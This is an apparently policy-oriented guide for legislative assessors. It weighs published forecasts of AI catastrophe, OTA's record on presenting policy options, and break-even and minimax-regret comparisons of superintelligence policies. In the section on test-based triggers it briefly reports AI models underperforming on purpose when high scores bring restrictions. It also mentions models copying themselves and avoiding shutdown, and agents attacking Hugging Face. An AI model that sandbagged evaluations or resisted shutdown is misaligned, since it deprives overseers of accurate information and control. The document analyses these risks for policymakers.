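An assessor who wants something more familiar could ask experts for a lowest and highest probability. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* already lets experts give bounds instead of a single figure. Bounds show how unsure an expert is, but not whether a low estimate comes from evidence of safety or from a lack of evidence of danger. Lohn's two questions show which it is, and they are useful even without a rule for combining the answers. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist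 who often criticizes these methods, agrees that they offer "a rich language for describing the evidence gathered".

An assessor could therefore print each expert's triplet beside the usual probability without combining the triplets. Readers may mistake a high Plausibility for a prediction. Lohn expects that ignorance about AI may produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" and lead to more aggressive policy. But any claim that nobody has studied is highly plausible in this sense, including a reassuring one. For the concerned camp in his example, the Plausibility of catastrophe is 99.85 percent and that of no catastrophe is 99.95 percent, so an assessor who prints one should print the other.

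## Whether published forecasts should inform the assessment

An assessor may not need to convene experts, because several groups already publish forecasts about advanced AI. These forecasts are free and recent, and legislators have probably seen the headlines. But probabilities of catastrophe, the forecasts a legislature would most want, are also the hardest to check.

### The expert panel's estimates

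The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, chosen because policymakers would be inclined to consult them. They include 119 specialists in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists, according to *Introducing LEAP*. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

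In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI catastrophe, defined as AI killing more than 10 percent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period. Today that would be more than 800 million people. The figures in the table's middle row come from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), and the rest come from its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

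| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress to 2030 is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If AI progress to 2030 is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Slow progress means that AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and rapid progress means that it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The top and bottom rows are conditional forecasts, which predict one thing assuming that another happens first. They are useful to a legislator who already has a view about how fast AI is improving and wants to know the risk at that pace.

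Forecasters thought faster progress would raise the risk because governments and the public would have less time to adapt. But the table does not show that slowing AI down would cut the risk fivefold, because a world with rapid progress might also differ in other ways, such as having weaker regulation. An assessor also cannot combine the rows using the panel's earlier figures for slow and rapid progress, because those were forecasts of panelists' votes.

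Other published figures are much higher. In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, experts gave each of 18 AI risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030, whereas the panel's median for the same year is 0.3 percent. Most of that gap probably comes from the definitions, because the Delphi study counted $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe. The panel's median expert gave a 62 percent chance that a smaller disaster, one that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage, would happen by 2050. If it did happen, the median expert gave a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives roughly 15 percent, which is much closer to the Delphi figures.

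A median also hides the spread of opinion. Across the panel's first three surveys, Murphy and colleagues attributed 51 percent of the variation in forecasts to disagreement between experts and 49 percent to each expert's own uncertainty. The experts' views are changing too. The Forecasting Research Institute asked twice between summer 2025 and spring 2026 how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

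### A forecast built from a model

The panel's median date for artificial general intelligence is 2050. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, expects comparable systems much sooner. Its 2025 scenario *AI 2027* described AI taking over programming and then becoming superintelligent within a single year.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. The term means AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone in the group, had given the superhuman researcher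 only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

One forecast is the median of many panelists' judgments, which they made for many different reasons. The other comes from the AI Futures Project, which models how AI speeds up AI research, feeds measurements into the model, and lets a few authors adjust the result. A reader can therefore see which measurement changed the second forecast.

This time it was mainly METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic's models are improving. METR spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. It concluded that since October 2025 the models' combined score on a set of tests had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI itself was responsible for about 80 percent of the extra speed. Lifland and colleagues put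 the speed-up due to AI at 1.7 times, which is close to what the two figures imply:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

An assessor can repeat the calculation with values other than METR's estimate of 1.9. METR's interval runs from 1.4 to 2.4. When METR changed its assumptions about how hard the test questions were, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and at 1.1 the speed-up due to AI would be only 8 percent. The 80 percent figure is a guess by METR's own account. METR also concluded that growth in computing power could not explain the acceleration, but its public report omits the supporting evidence.

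Lifland and colleagues then estimated a date in several ways. Simple extrapolations gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to runs that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026, gave a median of February 2027. Several of the methods use the same recent acceleration or other data from Anthropic, so they do not independently confirm one another.

The group acknowledged that even under Kokotajlo's version of the model, a speed-up this large by November had less than a 4 percent chance. It warned that it had published quickly and might have made modelling errors. In the same post, it called for a pause in frontier AI development. A legislature should know about this advocacy, as it should about a developer's, but it can still check the group's calculations.

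### The tournament of 2022

The best-known probabilities of human extinction from AI come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how 80 superforecasters and 89 experts went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The organisers offered rewards for accuracy and for giving reasons that helped others forecast better.

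Nobody could be rewarded after human extinction for having predicted it, so for long-run questions the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting one another's forecasts. The method should produce honest answers if careful thought brings people closer to the truth and they have no easier way to guess what others will say. Researchers had already tested it on the effects of Covid-19 policies, and the forecasts were as good as those from ordinary scoring.

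The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. A quarter of the AI experts said 12 percent or more, and another quarter said 0.25 percent or less. The organisers reported that "few minds were changed", even among the most active participants.

These figures are out of date, since participants stopped updating them a month before ChatGPT came out. An assessor should not treat them and the 2026 panel's 5 percent as a trend, because that panel had different members and considered a disaster that most of humanity could survive.

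### Who turned out to be accurate

By 2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* compares those answers with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI, and the superforecasters had underestimated it more. The table shows the probabilities both groups gave to the actual outcomes.

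| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The forecasting record doesn't establish that the experts were right about AI or that legislators should prefer their 3 percent to the superforecasters' 0.38 percent. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, partly because both were too optimistic about green technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to be capturing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

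Individual forecasters from both groups did much better than educated members of the public, but they did not beat two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". These rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving trends or unlikely events that did not happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat extending the trend.

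Accuracy on these near-term questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk, which is the most important result for an assessor. The record covers only 38 questions, and more answers will arrive in 2030. For now, nobody can use it to decide between 3 percent and 0.38 percent.

### The case for leaving the probabilities out

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should not base policy on any of these estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for estimating the risk of extinction from AI.

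One way to estimate the probability of an event is to count similar past cases, which together are called a reference class. For AI, people have tried the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone can build superintelligence or lose control of it.

Another way to make a forecast is to calculate it from a theory. That works for asteroids because scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls with size. Some researchers have tried to estimate when human-level AI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a brain. That assumption is much less certain than the physics of asteroids, and it can't be used to estimate the chance of losing control of AI.

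Forecasters are left with personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". When they read the tournament participants' reasons, they found speculation that anyone might offer, such as an AI cooling the planet to help its computers run faster. A forecaster's good record on other questions is not enough reason to trust such a forecast. No one would believe an unexplained claim that aliens will land next year just because the person making it had predicted elections well.

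They also make the political argument that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and that a number its own author cannot explain does not provide one. This is a strong objection to using a probability as the main ground for a ban enforced with prison sentences. It is weaker against spending public money on research or monitoring, which governments often do on the basis of contested judgments.

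### Can anyone measure skill at rare events?

To support their point about track records, Narayanan and Kapoor calculate how many forecasts it would take to show that one forecaster is better than another. In their example, forecasters F and G both know the true probability of every event they forecast, and those probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F reports the probabilities exactly. G does the same but never goes below 1 percent, so G gives a one-in-a-million event a probability of one in a hundred.

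Whether published forecasts should inform the assessment depends on how an evaluator scores them. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. When a one-in-a-million event does not happen, G's forecast of 1 percent receives a penalty of about 0.01 under the logarithmic score and 0.0001 under the Brier score. Both forecasters' penalties are tiny, though F's is smaller.

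Write ε for G's floor of 0.01. The calculation then keeps track only of rough sizes:

1. The floor matters only when the true probability is below ε, which is true of a share ε of all events.
2. On those events, F's average lead is about ε under the logarithmic score and ε² under the Brier score.
3. Averaged over all events, the lead is about ε², or 0.0001, under the logarithmic score and ε³, or 0.000001, under the Brier score.
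4. The variance of a single forecast's score is about 0.1, so luck moves the average of N forecasts by about √(0.1/N).
5. Luck has to be much smaller than the lead. This takes about 1/ε⁴ forecasts, or 100 million, under the logarithmic score, and 1/ε⁶, or a trillion, under the Brier score.

With 100 million forecasts, for example, luck moves the average by √(0.1/100,000,000), or about 0.00003. That is a third of F's lead under the logarithmic score. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates rare risks.

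That conclusion is too strong, because the calculation assumes that F and G forecast different events. Most of the luck comes from one of them getting easier questions. If both forecast the same events, their scores are identical on 99 percent of them, so that luck cancels out. About 100,000 forecasts would then be enough under either score. Roughly 1,000 of those would be for events with a true probability below 1 percent. G's forecasts imply that ten of these events will happen, and F's imply five.

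People would notice a larger error sooner. If G gave a 1 percent chance to each of 300 independent events whose true chance was one in a million, G's forecasts would imply a 95 percent chance that at least one would happen. Almost certainly none would, and people would start to doubt G.

But nobody has 300 independent events that resemble extinction from AI. The conclusion therefore rests mainly on the argument about reference classes, which still holds after the correction to the arithmetic.

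Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that published estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and worried people may be more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, which discourages estimates near zero. A forecaster who thinks the risk is equally likely to be one in 10,000 or one in ten will score best on average by reporting the mean, about 5 percent. But the mean is the right number for a legislator calculating expected deaths, and it misleads only readers who take it for a typical guess.

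### What defenders of forecasting reply

Defenders of explicit probabilities point out that everyone makes forecasts, including people who describe risks in words rather than numbers. Calling a risk "negligible" is a forecast that nobody can score. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to giving a number. When Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, described her 15 percent estimate of AI doom as optimistic, they wrote that it was about a thousand times too high for that label. By that standard, an optimistic estimate would be about 0.015 percent or lower.

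Legislators who refuse to state a probability still imply one when they decide. Suppose a safety rule would cause 1,000 deaths by delaying new medicines and would halve the chance of a disaster that kills 800 million people. On average, the rule prevents more deaths than it causes if the chance of the disaster is above 1,000 / (0.5 × 800,000,000), or one in 400,000. A legislator who rejects the rule because it would cause too many deaths is treating the chance as lower than that. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that legislators should not make such decisions by multiplying uncertain numbers. That position is reasonable, but legislators would then need another way to decide how much precaution is enough.

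Like AI, some other dangers have few comparable past cases on which to base a forecast. Only one war has involved nuclear weapons, but governments still have to judge which crises might lead to another. Forecasters on Metaculus put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34 percent in mid-December 2021 and at 70 percent in mid-February 2022, two weeks before the invasion. Some commentators were still confidently denying that month that Russia would invade. The example supports forecasting unusual events, though the forecasters had evidence from Russia's earlier invasions of its neighbours and from satellite images of its troops.

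Perhaps the best objection to the essay came from a reader, who argued that the uncertainty applies to both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reject restrictions on AI development, and say such restrictions would probably increase existential risk. If nobody can estimate that risk reliably, it is hard to see how they know what would increase it. They reply in advance that whoever wants to restrict freedom bears the burden of proof. That is a political principle, which a legislator can accept or reject without learning anything about AI.

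The lack of a do-nothing baseline for AI risk is a problem for both sides, as another reader noticed. An estimate of asteroid risk can leave out any attempt to deflect the asteroid, but companies make AI systems more controllable in the ordinary course of building products. Unless a survey specifies what governments and companies will do, one expert may answer 5 percent assuming strict regulation and another may give the same answer assuming none. Sarma and colleagues suggest asking for separate forecasts under different policies, from which a legislature would learn more about its own choices.

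### How forecasts of milestones have fared

Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of measurable milestones, such as test scores or effects on jobs, because forecasters can build a track record on them. (Narayanan co-wrote the expert panel's first paper.) The two critics still want to know how each question defines its terms. They agreed with a 96 percent forecast on Metaculus that machines would reach "parity" with human intelligence before 2040, but only because the question defined parity as passing certain graduate exams.

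Even if milestones are the acceptable kind of forecast, the panel's forecasts of them since 2024 have repeatedly been too low. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14 percent of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that a model reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. A reader replied that the set had only 15 problems and that earlier models had together already solved three, so the new model's five was a smaller step than it looked. By May 2026, METR's task measurements had also almost reached the panel's forecast for the end of the year.

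Bolder forecasters have made the opposite mistake. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later revised to about 75 percent. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their expected dates had hardly changed. By November they thought AI was speeding up research five months ahead of the scenario. A group can therefore overestimate how fast test scores will rise while underestimating how soon AI will speed up research, even within the same year.

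Forecast dates for artificial general intelligence have also drifted. Sarma and colleagues report that the median on Metaculus moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Forecasters who use evidence well should move their dates earlier at some times and later at others, so a long drift in one direction suggests that these forecasters kept reacting too slowly. They may since have caught up or overcorrected, so the drift does not show that 2033 is too late.

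Collective forecasts do better on ordinary subjects. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were biased in some highly consequential areas.

AI systems are now good at forecasting ordinary questions too. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found no statistically significant difference between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. The Forecasting Research Institute has started to publish AI models' estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe. In September 2026 the median of four models was 6 percent by 2050, three times the human experts' figure, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5 percent. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, considers it an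 open problem how far skill on ordinary questions carries over to unusual ones. The models' agreement with either worried or relaxed humans is therefore little evidence about the risk.

So the critics are right that milestone forecasts can be checked, but the checks have not yet identified a group whose dates deserve special trust. They have, however, allowed errors to be corrected quickly. It was clear within months that the panel's programming forecast was too low, whereas nobody may ever know whether 3 percent was a good estimate of the risk of extinction.

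### What an assessor can print

An assessment can include milestone forecasts as evidence, alongside the forecasters' earlier results on similar questions. If it tells a committee that a panel expects AI to complete an eight-hour software task by 2030, it should add that the same panel's forecast for the end of 2026 had nearly come true by May. The assessor should also include a simple extension of the current trend, since the tournament's forecasters were no more accurate than one.

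Probabilities of catastrophe need different treatment. An assessor can report them as the opinions of named groups, but should not use them as measurements in a cost-benefit sum. Leaving them out altogether would be a mistake, because legislators will meet them elsewhere without an explanation. For the 2026 panel, the assessor might write:

In mid-2026 the median member of a panel of AI experts gave a 5 percent chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. The median was 2 percent assuming AI remained a capable assistant in 2030, and 10 percent assuming it matched or surpassed the best humans by then. There are no past cases to check these estimates against. In an earlier tournament, people who forecast near-term events well were neither more nor less worried than others.

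The assessment should give the exact question, the date, the number of people who answered and the range of the middle half of answers directly below each forecast. It should also give the main reasons offered for high and low estimates, which a legislator can judge even if the numbers are guesses. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust the results of the 2022 tournament but praise it for publishing its reasoning. They say policymakers should ignore surveys that offer only aggregate figures.

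Reservations easily disappear when someone shortens a report. In February 2026 the institute's online summary called superforecasters the most "bullish" group about AI beating them at a forecasting test, with a median date of 2028. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that many of them had also said an early win would mean little, because the test favoured AI. Good Judgment has an interest because it sells human forecasts, but the institute's full report did contain the reservation that the summary left out. An assessor should put the main reservation in the same sentence or paragraph as the number, where a hurried aide is less likely to cut it.

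The assessment should also include the panel's forecasts of benefits, so that a committee considering the 10 percent risk knows what experts thought people might gain by accepting it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that most groups expected average life satisfaction to stay nearly flat even if progress is rapid.

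The AI Futures Project's date is best presented as a scenario with its assumptions stated. If METR's estimate is right, AI caused most of the acceleration and nobody slows down, AI could replace the best human researchers in 2027. Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts this way, just as military planners prepare for an attack without first agreeing on how likely it is. The assessor can then ask which laws and agencies would be ready by that date.

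Any such page will go out of date quickly. Lifland and colleagues changed their forecast substantially in under three months, less time than many committees take to publish a report. Sarma and colleagues suggest naming in advance the observations that would require a reassessment, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks by itself or automating more than half of AI research. An assessor could print these triggers beside the forecast and reissue the page when one occurs.

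## Writing the policy options and comparing them

An options-based report sets out several courses of action and their likely consequences without recommending one. The Congressional Research Service ended its report on the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) with four options for Congress: revive OTA, build up technology assessment in another congressional office, order more studies from the National Academies, or do nothing. The service was one of the offices that might have gained the work, so a recommendation from it would have been hard to trust.

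The usual argument for listing policy options without recommending one is that choosing a policy requires value judgments, which voters elect legislators to make. An office that serves both parties also needs the trust of both, and may lose one party's trust by taking sides. But a committee may reasonably want to know what people who studied the subject for two years would do. An assessor can compromise with a conditional recommendation, writing that if Congress wants early warning at the lowest cost, mandatory incident reports are the best way to get it, without saying that Congress should want this.

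### What OTA found when it reviewed its own work

In 1992 the director of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) asked five of his staff to examine the office's policy analysis. They read 18 reports, two from each OTA programme, and consulted congressional staff, former project directors and outside experts. Nearly everyone they spoke to thought OTA was the best office of its kind or close to it, but the internal report *Policy Analysis at OTA* (1993) openly criticised the office's policy options.

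Many of the staff believed the law barred them from making recommendations. The reviewers found no such ban in the 1972 act or in any rule from the board or a director. Seven of the 18 reports contained explicit or implicit recommendations anyway, and the reviewers thought three of those supported theirs well. Some reports labelled their recommendations as options, which is worse than recommending openly because the reader doesn't know to look for the argument.

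About eight of the reports had little or no analysis of their options, such as estimates of cost and effectiveness, discussion of possible side effects, or comparisons between options. Nearly all the project directors said they had put more work into describing the problem than into analysing solutions. The most common ways of developing options were staff brainstorming and the project director "sitting and thinking". A licensing system for AI developers needs more than common sense, though that may be enough for a small change to an existing programme.

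The reviewers also gave higher marks to the 13 reports about an existing problem than to the five about a new technology. They were unsure how much this meant in such a small sample, but suggested that existing problems may be easier to analyse than future ones. If so, OTA's methods would have been at their weakest on superintelligence.

### Keeping up with the technology

OTA's reports took 24 months on average. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts established by the UN General Assembly, cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that pace, AI would be able to complete tasks 11 to 64 times as long at the end of a 24-month report as at the beginning.

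GAO is no faster. It worked from June 2024 to May 2026 on *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a guide to assessing how well the United States competes in AI. Annual reports go out of date too. In February 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) stated that AI agents could not yet work by themselves for as long as a loss of human control would require. Five months later, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face. A committee that relied on the February report in August would have missed the most relevant evidence, although the attack does not prove that AI can escape human control permanently.

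The UN panel published a brief about the attack roughly two months after it happened, on 21 September. It released the brief unedited so that world leaders could have it at that week's General Assembly, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). But the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* points out that these quick briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the panel's annual reports. The UN's climate panel takes six or seven years over each assessment, partly so that outsiders can review the drafts thoroughly.

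OTA produced a few good reports quickly, including one on exploring the Moon and Mars. Those studies had long-serving project directors who already knew something about the subject, which suggests keeping a permanent team on AI instead of assembling one for each request. The team could also update parts of an assessment on different schedules, since an analysis of whether Congress can license software may stay accurate for years, while a summary of test results may be out of date in a few months.

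Late reports can still be useful. The OTA reviewers knew of several laws that Congress passed about five years after a report and that showed many signs of its influence. One outside expert urged OTA to resist requests for quick work, because such work took staff away from the long-term questions that no other federal office had time to consider.

### How current assessors avoid prescribing

Analysts following GAO's guide choose an outcome, pick ways to measure it, analyse the data and then develop policy options. The options therefore depend on the outcome chosen at the start. In GAO's example, the aim is to influence global technical standards, and the options follow from what helps a country do that. Four senators had asked about competitiveness, so GAO was right to answer that question. But an analyst using the guide would be unlikely to propose halting advanced AI, and a committee considering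 a halt would need options developed for that purpose. GAO also surveyed experts on which factors matter most and published the top five. Such a ranking shows a group's overall view but not how much its members disagree.

More than 100 experts advised Bengio and colleagues, who make no policy recommendations. They report that some experts consider loss of control implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention because the harm could be so severe. They trace the disagreement to different expectations about what AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave and how people will use it. That is a good explanation, but the reader can't tell from "some" and "others" whether the experts split evenly or ten to one.

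The contributors disagree about policy too. The chair, Yoshua Bengio, signed the statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. Sayash Kapoor helped write the report and Arvind Narayanan advised on it, and both oppose restricting AI development. Including people who disagree gives some protection against a one-sided account.

The UN panel, which Bengio co-chairs, describes its work as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". Its July report represents a broad consensus, and no member has to endorse every point. The panel says it cannot yet draw confident conclusions on some subjects, such as AI's effect on jobs and whether existing governance measures work. Even so, it says that a "balanced approach" would combine binding laws with voluntary measures, and calls a UN-based forum for discussion "one promising option". These recommendations are mild, but a government that relies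 entirely on voluntary measures could fairly ask why the panel thinks its approach is unbalanced.

### What a list of options leaves out

A list of policy options can steer readers without recommending any of them. OTA's reviewers found lapses of objectivity in seven of the 18 reports. One report explained how to carry out a policy without explaining why it was worthwhile. Only a few reports included options for less federal involvement, and an outside expert complained that OTA usually proposed more federal involvement instead of leaving problems to markets or the states. The reviewers thought this focus on federal action was partly reasonable in reports written for Congress, but warned that it could look like ideological bias.

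Definitions can also narrow the options. The UN panel describes AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that this leaves out the people who build them, so policies based on it may overlook developers' responsibility. GAO's definition does mention people, by referring to "human-defined objectives". The objection has some merit, although the panel discusses developers elsewhere and still considers laws that would bind them.

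Making a recommendation does not solve this problem, because whoever makes it has also left some options out. In 2018 Congress commissioned the National Academy of Public Administration to study the scientific advice Congress receives. The academy recommended strengthening existing offices and did not evaluate reviving OTA, because Congress had been building up GAO's work since 2002. That omission settled part of the question in advance, but the academy disclosed it and explained why, so readers could disagree.

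The assessor's list of options should include doing nothing and at least one option that each main camp would choose, with a note on what was left out and why. Letting supporters of each option correct its description also helps, since opponents of a policy seldom describe the best version of it.

### Five options for superintelligence

The table sets out five options that a committee might consider.

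| Option | What the law would do | If superintelligence is far off or safe | If it is near and dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new restriction | Leave existing laws and companies' own safety rules in place | No new costs | Companies can ignore or rewrite their own rules |
| Monitoring | Make developers report large training runs, test results and serious incidents, and admit inspectors | Modest costs, and better information about present harms | Earlier warning, but no new power to act on it |
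| Triggers | Impose set limits when a stated test result occurs | Cost of testing, and some false alarms | Works if the tests detect the danger in time |
| Licensing | Require permission to train or release the most capable systems | Delays, and an advantage for companies that can afford the paperwork | The regulator can refuse, if it understands the system |
| Prohibition until conditions are met | Ban superintelligence until scientists and the public accept that it is safe | Lost benefits for as long as the ban lasts | Strong protection if other countries also stop |

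The set of options leaves out a permanent ban, which the Sanders-Casar bill combines with licensing, because it differs from a conditional ban mainly in having no way to end. It also leaves out an international treaty and a government project to build superintelligence first, which would need separate studies of diplomacy and defence. The lack of a treaty option is a serious gap for anyone who thinks only a treaty could work.

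The entries in the table come mostly from reasoning, because there is little evidence about how well such laws work. The UN panel counted more than 40 ways to govern AI and found that hardly anyone measures their real-world effects.

People with very different aims support monitoring. OpenAI wants a law that makes companies disclose their progress towards self-improving AI. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from CNAS, a Washington think tank that studies national security, is about rivalry with China. It assumes that AI with human-level abilities is imminent or already exists, and recommends that the United States track both the inputs to such systems and their performance. It also recommends preparing to steal the technology if China gets it first.

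Monitoring is useful only if somebody can act on the results. Otherwise it costs money and prevents nothing. Decision theorists call such an option dominated, because another option, here doing nothing, is at least as good in every situation and better in some. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, report that researchers agree almost unanimously that a decision maker should discard dominated options first.

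### Restrictions that depend on test results

A trigger needs a named test, someone to run it, a result that sets off the restriction, the restriction itself and a way to lift it. For example, a law might require a developer to stop training stronger models if two independent evaluators find that its model can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The developer could resume once a regulator accepted that the problem was fixed.

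Members of Congress would not have to agree on whether or when this will happen. In the 2023 collaboration, the sceptics thought such a finding very unlikely by 2030, while the concerned group gave it a one-in-four chance. A sceptical member could support the trigger because it would probably never restrict anyone, and a concerned member could support it because it might lead to restrictions.

A policy that takes effect at a threshold would still require agreement on what the threshold is. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) warns that disputes over where a threshold lies, or whether someone has crossed it, can block action, as they have in climate negotiations. AI developers already have triggers in their own safety rules, but these differ substantially between companies, and outsiders have no reliable way to check whether a model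 has passed one. Bengio and colleagues write that it is hard to say when a model becomes dangerous enough to justify mandatory measures.

A trigger also rewards low scores. A company could test its models without much effort, and the models might perform below their ability. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which AI models scored lower than usual on ability tests when told that high scores would lead to restrictions. A law could reduce this problem by letting inspectors run tests without notice and by counting real incidents as well as test scores. It would be harder to protect against a model that becomes dangerous between tests.

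### How high would the risk have to be?

An assessor can compare options without an agreed probability by working out how high the risk would have to be for an option to be worth its cost. This is the break-even risk:

Break-even risk = cost of the option / (share of the risk it removes × loss from a catastrophe)

Suppose a pause in AI development costs 1 unit and halves the risk of a catastrophe that would cost 100 units. The pause is worthwhile if the risk is above 1 / (0.5 × 100), or 2 percent. If one unit is 1 percent of a year's world output, a loss of 100 units is a year's output and a loss of 10,000 units is a century's.

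The last two columns show which groups' median estimates of the risk by 2100 fall on each side of the line.

| Loss from a catastrophe | Pause pays if the risk is above | Estimates above the line | Estimates below the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | Concerned group (20%), 2026 expert panel (5%), AI experts in the 2022 tournament (3%) | Superforecasters in the tournament (0.38%), sceptical group (0.12%) |
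| 1,000 | 0.2% | The same three and the superforecasters | Sceptical group |
| 10,000 | 0.02% | All five | None |

The experts' disagreement about the risk determines whether the pause is worthwhile if the loss is 100, but not if it is 10,000, because even the sceptics' estimate is then six times the break-even risk. At the higher loss, anyone who still opposes the pause must be objecting to something else, such as the pause's cost or the claim that it halves the risk.

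If the pause removed only a tenth of the risk, the break-even figures would be five times as high, at 10, 1 and 0.1 percent. If the pause increased the risk by letting a less careful rival take the lead, no probability of catastrophe would justify it. The groups defined catastrophe differently. All the estimates run to 2100, but a short pause might affect only part of that period.

The choice of loss matters just as much. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare counting every future generation in the loss to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal reward outweighs any earthly sacrifice. Showing several losses, as the table does, lets legislators see at what point this assumption determines the answer.

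### Comparing regrets

Legislators using a break-even figure still have to judge whether the risk is above or below it. The minimax-regret rule, which the statistician Leonard Savage suggested in 1951, requires no probabilities. An option's regret in each possible world is its loss minus the smallest loss that any of the options would have produced in that world. Legislators using the rule choose the option whose largest regret is smallest.

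The losses in this example are invented. In the safe world, superintelligence would do no harm, and in the dangerous world it would cause a catastrophe unless somebody restricted it.

| Option | Loss in safe world | Loss in dangerous world | Regret in safe world | Regret in dangerous world | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new restriction | 0 | 100 | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Triggers | 3 | 30 | 3 | 20 | 20 |
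| Prohibition | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Prohibition has the smallest worst-case regret, at 10. But suppose that prohibition leads to a loss of 25 in both worlds because it delays valuable medicines. Its largest regret rises to 25. Triggers then have the smallest worst-case regret, at 5, because they lose only 5 more than prohibition in the dangerous world. The ranking changes when the loss from prohibition is 15, so a committee that accepted the other numbers would only need to decide whether the true loss is above or below 15.

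Maximin, a more cautious rule, compares options only by their worst outcomes. It would favour prohibition even if that meant a loss of 25, because triggers could lead to a loss of 30. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that combine the climate and the economy, describes maximin as often too conservative and discusses regret as an alternative.

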